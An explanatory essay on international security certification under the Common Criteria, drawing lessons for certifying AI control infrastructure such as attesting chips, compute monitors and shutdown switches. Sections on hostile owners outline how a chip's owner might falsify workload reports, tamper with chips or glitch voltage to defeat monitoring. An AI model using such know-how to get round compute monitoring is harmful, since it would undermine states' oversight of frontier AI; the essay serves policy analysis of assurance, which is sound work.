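# What International Security Certification Teaches About Assuring AI Control Infrastructure

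## What does a security certificate say, and what would one cover in frontier AI?

A security certificate for a computer product is an official statement that someone independent of the maker has examined the product against written requirements. Governments often require one before they buy a product. A ministry buying a firewall, which filters traffic between an office network and the internet, has neither the time nor the source code to examine it, so it relies on someone who had both. Most such certificates are based on the Common Criteria, the international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for evaluating the security of computer products. Since 1998, a group of states has accepted one another's certificates under a non-binding agreement, now called the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (the Recognition Arrangement).

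Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the data centres that train and run them, raises a similar problem. If states ever agree to watch or limit what happens in those data centres, they will depend on chips, monitors and switches that others built and control. Each state will want reason to believe the equipment works.

In 1970 a task force led by Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation advised the US Defense Department on protecting secrets in shared computers, and its recommendations included official certification. The department's Orange Book of 1983 graded systems from D up to A1, with each grade combining certain security functions with a certain depth of checking. In the early 1990s France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain merged their schemes into a European standard, ITSEC, which separated the two. The vendor chose the functions, and the grade measured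 only how thoroughly an evaluator had checked them. Later that decade the Common Criteria merged the American, European and Canadian standards and kept this separation.

Mutual recognition came with the new standard and is meant to spare vendors repeat evaluations of the same product, which might otherwise number ten for a vendor that sells in ten countries. The Common Criteria portal now lists 18 states that issue certificates and 18 more that only accept them.

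### One firewall, from claim to certificate

The genugate 11.0 is a firewall from genua, a company near Munich. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, 2026) certified it on 23 February 2026 and published the certification documents.

The vendor starts by writing a security target, which states what the product protects, against whom and under which assumptions. The laboratory later evaluates the product against this document, so its wording matters. In its security target, genua names the data and functions of the customer's internal network as the main thing to protect. It lists six threats, including an attacker who sends malformed packets through the firewall, one who guesses an administrator's password and one who tampers with a software update. The first assumption it lists is that the operator has a proper plan for the whole firewall system.

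The security target also defines the target of evaluation, which is the exact product, or part of a product, that the laboratory examines. That part can be surprisingly small. The physical genugate consists of two computers in series. The first ends every incoming connection, inspects what arrives and passes on what the rules allow. The second is a simpler packet filter that serves as a further barrier in front of the internal network. genua included only some of the first computer's software in the target of evaluation. The operating system's network layer is included, but memory management, device drivers and file systems are not. The hardware, the virus scanner, the methods for authenticating users and the entire second computer are also excluded. Some limit is reasonable because no laboratory can examine everything, but the customer buys and depends on the whole product.

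A vendor may also claim a protection profile, a reusable set of security requirements for a class of products. A profile makes products easier to compare, because every vendor that claims it starts from the same requirements. ND iTC (2026), an international technical community for network devices, issued the current module for firewalls on 30 March. It builds on ND iTC's *collaborative Protection Profile for Network Devices* (2025), which people from industry, government agencies, test laboratories and universities wrote. genua didn't claim a profile, but took its threats and assets from a German government catalogue for firewalls that protect low-level classified information, and wrote requirements specific to its product.

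Both routes are in regular use. IPA's *認証製品リスト* (2026), a Japanese government agency's list of certified products, shows eleven new certificates for firewalls and similar products between January and July 2026. Seven are based on a protection profile, and the other four carry an evaluation assurance level. Fortinet, an American vendor, has a protection-profile certificate from the United States and an assurance-level certificate from the Netherlands for version 7.2 of its firewall software.

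An evaluation assurance level (EAL) is a grade from 1 to 7 for how deeply a laboratory examined a product, not for how secure the product is. Each level in Common Criteria (2022) is a package of tasks that adds to the one below. The attack potential that the product must withstand also rises with the levels. Attack potential measures the effort an attack requires, based on the attacker's expertise, resources, motivation and opportunity.

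| Level | Official name | Main additions to the examination | Attack potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Tests of the finished product against its documentation; the developer need not help | Basic |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Design information and test results from the developer | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller test coverage; controls on the place where the developer works | Basic |
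| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | More design detail; source code | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | Design descriptions in a restricted notation with defined meaning | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | A mathematical model of the security policy | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Mathematical descriptions of the design; the laboratory repeats all the developer's tests | High |

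Two firewalls certified at EAL4 may have been checked against quite different claims. A product with one modest claim checked to EAL6 can protect its owner less than a product with broad claims checked to EAL2. genua chose EAL4 and added four requirements. The most demanding is a vulnerability analysis otherwise required only at EAL6 and EAL7.

Once the claims are written, the vendor hires an accredited evaluation laboratory, usually a company, to test the product. secuvera, which evaluated the genugate firewall, says in *genua genugate 11 erfolgreich nach Common Criteria 3.1 re-zertifiziert* (2026) that it analysed the security functions, reviewed how genua develops and manufactures the product, and searched extensively for vulnerabilities. According to BSI, the testers repeated a sample of genua's own tests, ran further tests on an isolated network, analysed source code and then attacked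 the firewall. They picked the hardware model for each test procedure at random instead of trying every attack on every model, because they reasoned that the functions do not depend on the hardware. No attack of high potential succeeded, but that result assumes the operator takes every measure the developer prescribes.

Finally, the certification body, usually a government agency, reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate. BSI also monitors each evaluation while it runs, so that different laboratories interpret the criteria and award ratings in the same way. This monitoring helps explain why the certificate came only four days after secuvera finished on 19 February. It also helped that an earlier version of genugate had been certified since 2021, so the evaluators could reuse some old results and concentrate on what had changed.

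### What the certificate asserts

The genugate certificate means that genua made certain claims about parts of its firewall, that the laboratory secuvera checked those claims to the depth of EAL4 plus four additions, and that BSI found the laboratory's conclusions consistent with the evidence. It does not mean that the firewall is secure. BSI writes on the certificate that it is "not an endorsement" and that nobody gives a warranty. Vendors tend to describe the result more favorably. In secuvera's press release, genua's managing director Matthias Ochs described the evaluation as confirmation that the platform demonstrably protects the most demanding environments in the world.

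BSI certified only one version, in one evaluated configuration, for an operator who follows the manual. It did not rate the strength of the cryptographic algorithms, though it did list which of them reach a common benchmark. The certificate runs until February 2031, but attackers improve in the meantime, so BSI recommends a fresh assessment about once a year for users who need current results. A security patch creates an uncertified version, and BSI leaves it to the customer to decide whether to install it and to ask the vendor for a new certification. secuvera applied a recent ISO specification that should make this easier by letting genua have updates assessed while the certificate is valid and attached to it as an addendum.

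Common Criteria (2022) is just as cautious, warning that unsuitable methods or irrelevant security properties can make an evaluation meaningless. It tells buyers to check whether the properties examined match their needs. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) is a new edition that replaces this first part of the standard, but the genugate certificate is based on the 2022 text.

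The certificate is still useful, but mostly to a buyer who reads the security target rather than just the "EAL4" on a brochure. That buyer knows that an outsider studied the code and tried to break in, and understands the limits of what the vendor promises.

A relying state, meaning a foreign government that bases a decision on a certificate it did not issue, gets somewhat less again. IPA lists the genugate for Japanese readers at EAL4 with additions, but BSI notes on the certificate that the Recognition Arrangement covers only the components of EAL2 and procedures for fixing flaws.

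### AI control infrastructure

The equivalent of the firewall in frontier AI is a group of devices called AI control infrastructure. It consists of the chips, monitoring equipment and shutdown systems that let people check, limit or stop uses of frontier AI computing.

The chips are the processors that train and run the models. For example, a data-centre chip can use a secret key installed at the factory to sign an attestation, which is a report a device produces about its own identity, software or activity. Someone elsewhere can then check that the chip is genuine and runs approved software. Monitoring equipment measures computing activity from outside the chip. A sealed recorder on the cables between servers, for instance, could log how much data passes, and an inspector could use the log to judge whether thousands of chips are working together on a single training run. A shutdown system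 stops the work, for example through a controller that cuts power to a hall of servers when an authorised person gives the order.

A certificate for the chip would have to cover the claim that its reports are accurate and its limits hold. A certificate for the recorder would have to cover the claim that it captures everything that matters, and one for the order to stop would have to cover the claim that the order takes effect.

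As of December 2026 there appears to be no international certificate for a monitor for AI computing, an off-switch for it or a chip that restricts it. The announcements in Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025), which run from late 2016 to December 2025, concern protection profiles for network devices, disk encryption, databases, biometrics, office printers, application software and dedicated security components. None concerns these three devices. The announcements page is not a complete register, and some component inside such equipment may well hold an ordinary certificate, as many security chips do. But even with proof that a chip stores its keys safely, a foreign government would not know whether the reports from a data centre are true.

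### Owners who want the device to fail

A customer who buys a genugate wants it to work, because if it fails, intruders can reach the customer's own network. The customer therefore has good reason to follow the manual, guard the administrator's password and install updates. Common Criteria (2022) treats this kind of owner as the normal case. It defines an asset as something the product's owner presumably values, and notes that security targets typically assume administrators who always follow the rules. genua follows this pattern by defining an Administrator, an Auditor and an Attacker, and attributing every threat to the Attacker. The laboratory did test for attackers inside the organisation as well as outside it, but an attacker on the staff is a different problem from an owner who wants the product to fail.

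The owner of a restricted AI chip may want it to report falsely. Suppose a state allows a foreign company to buy ten thousand chips on condition that they report their workload. The company, or the government behind it, could gain a great deal if the chips reported modest workloads while training something much larger. It keeps the chips in its building for years and can ruin a few hundred while learning to tamper with them. The device protects the accuracy of the reports, which has no value to this owner. BSI certifies a product on the condition that the operator follows the manual and keeps the product in the specified environment, and this owner would readily break those conditions.

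The relying party also changes. A company that buys a firewall both owns the device and relies on it. With a restricted chip, the owner and the relying state are separate parties and may be rivals. The relying state cannot freely enter the building to inspect the chip. If the certification body belongs to the owner's side, the relying state will distrust the certificate as well as the chip. The owner, in turn, suspects that if its rival trusts a device, the rival may have rigged it for spying.

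States have had little practice at this under the Recognition Arrangement. The Common Criteria portal lists 36 members, and neither China nor Russia is among them. India and Pakistan are both members, so the arrangement includes states on bad terms. But a Pakistani agency that accepts an Indian certificate for a firewall still installs and runs the firewall itself, for its own protection.

Security certification already deals with some hostile owners. A bank card has to keep its secret keys even from the customer who carries it. The European Union requires Common Criteria certificates for the tachograph, the recorder in a lorry that logs driving hours, which a haulier may want to falsify. Common Criteria does not require every security target to place the same trust in administrators, so a laboratory can evaluate a device against the person who holds it. But the bank can cancel the card,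 and a police officer can stop the lorry, open the recorder and fine the firm. A state that relies on a chip in a rival's data centre cannot send police to inspect it, and the party trying to defeat the chip may be a government with its own semiconductor laboratories.

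## What does an evaluation cost, and what does the money buy?

Equipment that has to withstand a hostile government needs a deep examination, which is expensive. The American Common Criteria scheme, run by the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), ran into this problem early. For *Information Assurance* (2006), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, surveyed 24 federal agencies about the scheme and interviewed vendors, laboratories and officials. Its figures are twenty years old, but most of the difficulties behind them remain.

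### The bill in the early years

The vendor and the laboratory negotiate the price of each evaluation, which depends on the product and the assurance level. Yasin (2004), in *NIAP chief touts Common Criteria*, reported ranges that Jean Schaffer, then NIAP's director, got from the laboratories. An evaluation at EAL2 cost $100,000 to $170,000 and took four to six months. An evaluation at EAL4, two levels higher, cost roughly three to four times as much, $300,000 to $750,000, and took one to two years.

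Laboratory officials told GAO that vendors also needed about six months on average to write the required documents before testing could start. A vendor that kept its documents up to date could go faster the next time, but newcomers tended to underestimate the work.

The government was also short of validators, who review the laboratories' results for NIAP. In fiscal year 2005, NIAP lost about four government validators and six contractors, and many of the rest were nearing retirement. The number of products under evaluation had grown from about 20 in fiscal year 2002 to 142 in February 2006. More money would have helped only slowly, because a new validator needed 12 to 24 months to become proficient.

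The delay affected buyers. Of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products, 10 told GAO that the versions on the official list were not the most current, and 7 said that the list lacked products they needed.

### What agencies and vendors got for it

Even so, 15 of the 18 agencies reported benefits. Eleven said the list helped them decide what to buy, and nine valued the thorough product documentation. NIAP officials said that evaluators found software flaws in nearly every product and that an average evaluation led to two or three fixes. According to Schaffer, testing removed exploitable flaws from 30 percent of products, and vendors added or extended security features in about 40 percent.

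Six of the seven vendors that GAO visited said evaluation had improved how they develop products. This may be the most valuable result of an evaluation because, unlike the certificate, better habits carry over to the next version and to other products.

Most of this evidence comes from people who ran the scheme or took part in it. Vendors could also drop a flawed function from the evaluation instead of fixing it, and NIAP had collected no data to measure its own effectiveness. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, made the opposing case in *Under attack*, a 2007 Route Fifty article. He would have accepted evaluations that cost $10,000 and took a few weeks, but he thought that if they cost millions, vendors should spend the money on improving the product instead. It is reasonable to ask which use of the money improves security more, but nobody had the figures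 to compare them.

### Fees and queues since then

Recent public prices for Common Criteria are scarce. *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites an average of $250,000 per certification and a usual duration of six months to a year. The total includes the vendor's own staff time, consultants, laboratory fees and, in some countries, a fee to the certification body. An evaluation against a protection profile costs less because the vendor has less to write. About 60 people answered the questions on obstacles to certification in the paper's own survey, from late 2021. Some 54 percent of them called evaluation too expensive for what it adds to the product, but 61 percent rejected the statement that certification adds nothing.

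Better current figures exist for FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. These are the chips or software libraries that encrypt data and hold keys, and an AI chip that signs attestations would probably contain one. As with Common Criteria, an accredited laboratory tests the module and a government body reviews the report. The US standards agency, NIST, charges $16,000 to $19,000 in 2026 to review a new module, depending on the security level, up from $8,000 to $10,000 in late 2021. This fee is a small part of the total, which ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* puts at $200,000 or more over 18 to 30 months, including laboratory and consultancy costs.

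That duration dates from a time when modules waited almost two years for a reviewer. The programme began accepting modules under the new standard in 2022 and had validated just 19 by February 2024, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*. It then began issuing interim certificates, which ran for two years instead of five, and atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* describes their assurance as reduced, because the reviewers checked the modules less rigorously. The programme thus shortened its queue partly by checking less, which would be a poor remedy for equipment that rival states depend on.

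The queue has since become much shorter. In September 2025, Lawlor (2025) counted 236 modules in process and estimated that about 15 people were working on them. The programme hoped to clear the queue by mid-2026. On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* held 182 modules, but only 12 were waiting for a review to begin. Eight of those had waited less than a month, and the other four had waited since 2025. NIST starts a review only after the laboratory has paid, so NIST may not be responsible for the delay.

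Most of the remaining time now goes into the review and the exchange of questions that follows. *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026) announced that the software company SafeLogic had submitted a module on 19 May 2026, after its laboratory finished testing. Six months later, NIST and the laboratory were still resolving comments on the module.

### Shallow evaluations of frozen versions

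Deeper evaluations cost more, and the vendor has to pay again when the product changes. Suppose a vendor releases a new version every year and wants each one evaluated at EAL4. At the 2004 prices, and without reusing earlier work, it would pay $300,000 to $750,000 a year. Because each evaluation takes one to two years, the vendor would still have no certificate for the version it was selling. It is cheaper to freeze one version and have a laboratory examine it only as deeply as customers demand.

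Of the 186 certified products that Route Fifty counted, 128 were at EAL3 or below, 53 were at EAL4, and only five were above that. Cost is probably not the only reason so few went higher. The Recognition Arrangement at that time covered nothing above EAL4, so a vendor gained little abroad by going further. Cost also affected vendors unequally. In Nextgov's *GAO* (2006), the analyst John Pescatore said that large vendors could afford millions of dollars for evaluations, while a database start-up told Sun and colleagues that even $100,000 was too much.

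The operating system Ubuntu shows how far a review can fall behind the product. Version 22.04 came out in April 2022, and the next version with long-term support, 24.04, came out in April 2024. On 24 November 2026, more than two and a half years after the newer version's release, NIST still listed five cryptographic modules from version 22.04 as unfinished, along with two from version 24.04. Customers may have had interim certificates to rely on in the meantime. The same list shows two successive releases of Check Point's firewall software, R82.10 and R82.20, under review at the same time.

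AI chips change faster than this. Nvidia, the largest seller, has aimed since 2024 to release a new generation every year. If a laboratory started evaluating a new chip on its release day and took as long as EAL4 evaluations used to take, the chip would be one or two generations behind by the time it was certified. That may be tolerable for the hardware, because data centres keep chips for years and a relying state would want to know about the installed chips as much as the newest ones.

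Firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip, is the harder case. Makers issue security fixes between chip generations, and installing one moves the chip off its certified version, as a patch does with the genugate. The owner of a restricted AI chip might want to keep a known vulnerability, and could cite the certificate as a reason not to install the fix.

Several arrangements reduce the problem. When GAO reviewed NIAP, it already let vendors submit only the changes in a new version, and the addendum that secuvera prepared for in the genugate evaluation has a similar purpose. NIST charges $2,500 to review a fix for a known vulnerability and $5,500 for a larger update, in addition to the laboratory's fee. These discounts depend on someone correctly judging that a change does not affect the rest of the product, and that judgment is harder to accept from a rival's vendor.

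If a few modules perform all of a product's security functions, the laboratory may be able to examine only those. For AI chips, this is a strong reason to put the reporting and limiting functions in a small, separate part that most new chip generations and firmware updates leave unchanged. A vendor could also begin the evaluation before release, and GAO met one that had done so. But a year later NIAP's next director, Audrey Dale, told Route Fifty that NIAP wanted finished products. A scheme for AI chips would do better to start while the design can still change, since nobody can patch a fault in the silicon once the chip is made.

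### AI-written proofs

Formal verification has long been the most thorough kind of examination. It uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written specification for every input the specification allows, not just the inputs someone tested. Such proofs used to take rare experts years to complete. The best-known example, for the core of the seL4 operating system, took about 20 person-years.

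AI has begun to change this. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a much larger project by the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem. Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

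The comparison with seL4 makes the new work look somewhat stronger than it is. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires. Claude's proofs are narrower. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that 239 test programs built from the libraries finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The guarantee holds for inputs under 64 megabytes on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Still, attackers often exploit memory errors, and ruling them out in 123 libraries would have been prohibitively expensive at the old price.

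Other groups are extending the method. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, the processor family in most servers. x86 is harder to model than RISC-V. Both projects verify the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler that translated it from source code.

Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* why this task suits AI. A small program called a proof checker tests every step and rejects any invalid proof, however convincing it looks, so the AI can make mistakes and try again. A relying state could run the checker on its own computers and would not have to trust the laboratory, the vendor or the AI, an advantage that ordinary laboratory work lacks. But the state would need the compiled code and the specification, which a vendor might refuse to give to a rival government.

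So one part of a deep evaluation has become much cheaper. AI may well draft much of the paperwork too. But the laboratory still has to attack the finished product, and the certification body still needs people who can judge the result.

### What a proof leaves unproved

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get cheaper, the hard part becomes writing the specification and choosing the assumptions. Their employer sells verification services, but there is evidence for their point. Cryspen, which makes a formally verified cryptography library, invited outsiders to find bugs that its proofs should have caught. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports three, including a wrong rounding constant in the specification, so a proof against that specification would confirm the wrong answer. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with Cryspen at the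 time, but it names the file and line so others can check. For an AI chip, someone would have to define exactly what an accurate report of a workload is, and two rival states would have to agree on that definition before any proof could help them.

Errors can also occur in the software around the verified part. *Who Watches the Watchers*, a blog post by kirancodes, describes two such bugs in lean-zip, a compression library with proofs for its core. One was in the unverified code that reads ZIP file headers. The other was in the runtime shared by every program written in the same language, which the proofs assumed to be correct.

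These proofs also assume that the physical processor matches the model they use. The chip may differ from the model because of a design fault or because someone altered it during manufacture. An owner with a good laboratory can also disturb the voltage until the chip skips an instruction, which the model does not allow for.

Finally, a proof applies to one exact file. An inspector in a rival's data centre would still need to check that the ten thousand chips in the racks are running that file, and that no other chips in the building are doing the work instead.

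## What happens when the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory?

Under the Common Criteria, the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory that searches its product for flaws. A relying state cannot repeat that search the way it can rerun a proof checker on its own computers, so it has to trust that the laboratory looked hard.

Under the first plan for certifying computers, testers would have worked for the government, not the vendor. In the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), usually called the Ware Report, Willis Ware's task force wanted "expert technical personnel acting for the Responsible Authority" to test any computer that handled classified information. The Responsible Authority was the head of the department or agency that ran the computer, who also decided how long and how thorough the tests should be. The task force wanted outsiders to do some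 of the testing, and it recommended unannounced attempts to break into sensitive systems. One of its two models for a national certifier was an agency that a contractor would staff and operate, but that contractor would still have worked for the government, which stood to lose its secrets if the tests were poor.

Under the Orange Book, the US National Security Agency (NSA) did the evaluations itself, as Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) recount in *How Certification Systems Fail*. Under the Common Criteria, which replaced it, the vendor chooses and pays a commercial laboratory. The four American laboratories that NSA announced as approved for the new standard were all companies. Murdoch and colleagues accept that the change had good economic reasons. A government that did all the testing would need far more experts, and NIAP struggled to keep enough just to review the laboratories' work.

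### The conflict of interest

Suppose a vendor can choose among several licensed laboratories. Its customers look for the certificate and the assurance level, but few ask who did the testing, so the choice of laboratory makes no difference to sales. A laboratory that asks fewer questions saves the vendor time and money and is likely to get the vendor's next product too, while a stricter one finds more problems, delays the launch and may lose the vendor's business. After some years, the strict laboratories have to relax their standards or shrink.

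A laboratory can test too little without anyone taking a bribe. A tester can always try one more attack, so someone has to decide when to stop, and a laboratory working for an agreed price has a reason to stop early. *Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) adds that the same problem affects protection profiles, since anyone can write one and pay a laboratory to evaluate it.

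There is little direct evidence that laboratories become lenient when vendors choose and pay them. Murdoch and colleagues report that laboratories with high standards complain of losing business, but a laboratory that loses business for other reasons might say the same. Some vendors also want a thorough examination, especially if they would bear the losses from a flaw. NIAP's officials told GAO that evaluators found flaws in nearly every product, which would be odd if vendors were paying only for leniency. But those could be easy flaws, found by laboratories that missed harder ones.

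### Safeguards without a visible penalty

Governments recognised this conflict of interest and added three safeguards. An accreditation body checks that the laboratory is competent, and the certification body licenses it and reviews its report on each product. France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, checks a laboratory's quality system, command of the evaluation method, confidentiality and technical skill before licensing it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2022) also qualifies the evaluators inside each laboratory and oversees the technical work. Its certifiers are government employees bound by the government's conflict-of-interest rules.

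These checks probably stop a laboratory from inventing results or skipping required tests. They are less likely to catch a lack of effort or imagination, because the report lists the attacks the laboratory tried, and the reviewer has to work out which others it should have tried. Laboratories under full government review have missed serious flaws, including ROCA and EUCLEAK in certified security chips.

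The final deterrent is the loss of the laboratory's licence, but Murdoch and colleagues knew of no case in which an agency had revoked one. Drimer and colleagues had suggested two reasons for this in 2008. Revoking a licence undermines confidence in the whole system, since it calls into question every certificate based on that laboratory's work. It may also drive evaluation work abroad.

The rules have since become stricter, at least in the United States. NVLAP (2018), the American accreditation programme for laboratories, announced a points system modelled on the one for driving licences. A Common Criteria laboratory collects points for poor work over two years, and NVLAP suspends its accreditation if it reaches the maximum. The system still appears in NIST's *Common Criteria Testing LAP*, which also requires each laboratory to complete at least one commercial evaluation a year under NIAP's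 oversight.

Even so, there appears to be no public record of any agency revoking a Common Criteria laboratory's licence for poor work. That is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a laboratory in trouble can leave quietly. Regulators in other fields penalise laboratories publicly. CPSC (2024), the US regulator for consumer products, permanently stopped accepting tests from a laboratory in Shenzhen after finding evidence that a manufacturer had exerted undue influence on it. FDA's *Withdrawn ASCA Testing Laboratories* lists medical-device laboratories that lost their accreditation, some after the agency found data integrity problems. Laboratories have more reason to fear a penalty when they know that others have received one.

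### The British card terminals

In 2007 Drimer and colleagues examined two of the most widely used card-payment terminals in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. Shoppers type their PINs into these terminals, so they have to protect the cardholder even from a dishonest shop. Both models had passed Visa's security evaluation. One way to meet Visa's requirement was to show that defeating the tamper protection would cost more than $25,000 per terminal. The Ingenico had also passed what APACS, the British banks' trade association, called a Common Criteria evaluation. The protection profile for that evaluation required the terminal to resist this kind of tampering.

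The researchers bought the terminals online for less than $20 each. They found that a person with basic technical skills and cheap equipment could record card details and PINs from either model. They repeated the demonstration for the BBC in a London shop, with the owner's consent.

In November 2007, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson wrote to Visa, APACS, the two manufacturers and GCHQ, the intelligence agency then responsible for Common Criteria certification in Britain. They asked for the evaluation reports, and whether the laboratories would lose their licences. Visa and Ingenico never answered. Verifone, which by then owned Dione, referred them to the others. APACS denied that the evaluations were defective and kept the terminals in service. It refused to name the laboratory or release its report, which it said was covered by a non-disclosure agreement. It also argued that the attack was harder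 than the researchers claimed and that very few terminals had been compromised. *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices* (2009) notes that a court later convicted a defendant of £2 million of fraud through tampered terminals.

GCHQ gave a different answer. It said the Recognition Arrangement requires the report on a certified product to be public. The Ingenico had no public report because it had no certificate. A licensed laboratory had "evaluated" the terminal, but no government body had reviewed the work and "certified" it. According to the researchers' summary, *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, GCHQ had no knowledge of the device. APACS had approved it on the basis of the secret report.

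GCHQ objected only to false claims that a product was "certified" and let anyone call a product "evaluated". The distinction was hard to follow even for people who looked it up, because the official website listed certified products under the title "List of Evaluated Products". The site changed the title after the researchers published. In November 2009 the list still contained no card terminals.

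No one could discipline the laboratory either. APACS said this was a matter for the certification body that had licensed it, but would not say which country that body was in.

The case is better evidence of what can happen without government review and public reports than of a failure in the official scheme, which never examined the terminal. The only checks left were a laboratory paid by the vendor and a trade association with its own interest in the result. The researchers estimated that the banks had saved perhaps $1 a card on 70 million accounts by issuing a cheaper type of card that depended more heavily on the terminal. Leniency may not be the whole explanation, however. Drimer and colleagues doubted that any small, cheap terminal could have met the requirements. If they were right, an honest laboratory would have had to fail the product.

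### Five laboratories and one flaw

As a made-up example, suppose a product has one serious flaw, and five licensed laboratories would catch it with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. A vendor that wants an easy pass and knows the laboratories' reputations hires the last one, so the chance of catching the flaw is 0.5. If the certification body picks the laboratory at random instead, the chance rises to 0.7, the average of the five.

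If the certification body draws two different laboratories at random, the flaw gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, the chance of that is the product of their individual chances of missing it. This is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for the best pair and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for the worst. The average over all ten possible pairs is 0.085, so the chance that at least one of the two laboratories catches the flaw is about 0.92.

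Assuming that laboratories miss flaws independently is optimistic, because they follow the same method and some flaws are hard for any laboratory to find. In the worst realistic case, the weaker laboratory catches only flaws that the stronger one also catches, so the second laboratory helps only by giving another chance of drawing a good one. The pair then catches the flaw with a probability of 0.8. The probability would also be 0.8 if the vendor had to hire two laboratories and chose the two most lenient, provided their misses were independent. A second laboratory therefore helps even without random assignment, but it roughly doubles the laboratory fees.

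The example also leaves out how laboratories would respond to random assignment. They would no longer gain work by being lenient or lose it by being strict, so the five probabilities might rise over time. The probabilities might also fall, because a laboratory that is sure of its share of the work can save money by doing less. Random assignment therefore needs some check on quality.

### The auditors of Gujarat

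Nobody seems to have run this experiment on security laboratories, but economists have run it on environmental auditors. In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring factories with high pollution potential to get a yearly audit. At the time, the factories hired and paid their own auditors. The system had safeguards much like those for security laboratories. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

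Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and placed about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the real cost of the work. Plants under the old rules paid 24,000 rupees on average, which was often too little to cover all the required measurements.
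- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned more and the least accurate earned less.

Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old rules. Auditors at those plants had falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. The gap was wider than average for airborne particles from boiler chimneys, where auditors reported 93 percent of plants as within the limit but 59 percent were above it in the repeat readings.

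The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Nearly all of that reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties.

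The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from assigning auditors at random. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also doubt that the changes would work well separately. A fixed fee does little if the plant can still choose a friendly auditor, and an assigned auditor whose work nobody checks can take the fee and invent the numbers.

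The regulator made random assignment compulsory in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The new guidelines also require someone to double-check the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

### How far the result carries over

A security laboratory has the same incentive, and the experiment is good evidence that this incentive can corrupt reports despite safeguards on paper. A similar reform would probably have a smaller effect in security certification, however. Many auditors in Gujarat seem to have made up readings, and the regulator barely read their reports. A certification body reads a laboratory's report closely and may watch the tests, so there is less fabrication to remove. We don't know how much less, because nobody has published comparable repeat checks of Common Criteria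 evaluations.

Such checks would also be harder to do. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later and compare two numbers. But if a second laboratory finds a flaw that the first one missed, the first may have been careless or just unlucky, and it would take many such comparisons to tell which. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A certification body could get around the problem in the same way, by planting a flaw in a test version of a product, but the vendor would have to help and not tell the laboratory.

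Security laboratories also need to know more about what they examine than the plant auditors did. An auditor spent about three days a year at each plant, while an evaluator may spend months learning one design, and secuvera could reuse some earlier results on genua's firewall. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning a client's business is expensive, and a certification body could assign a laboratory for several years and then rotate it. The body would have to draw from laboratories with the right skills, and there might be only two or three for an advanced AI chip. The vendor would also have to show its design to a laboratory it had not chosen.

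The hardest problem for AI control infrastructure is settling whom the laboratory works for. Gujarat did not have this problem, because its regulator answered to one government, much as Ware's Responsible Authority did, and everyone knew whom the auditors were supposed to work for. Drimer and colleagues thought the ideal evaluator would represent the users, and the next best would be a hostile laboratory. Between rival states, the relying state's own laboratory would be both, but the vendor's government might refuse to let it see the design. Random assignment would not solve this by itself. If all the laboratories in the draw are in the vendor's country, their government can still tell them what to find, even if their fees no longer depend on the vendor. Any rule for assigning laboratories would also have to specify which countries' laboratories take part.

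## How can a product meet its security profile and still be insecure?

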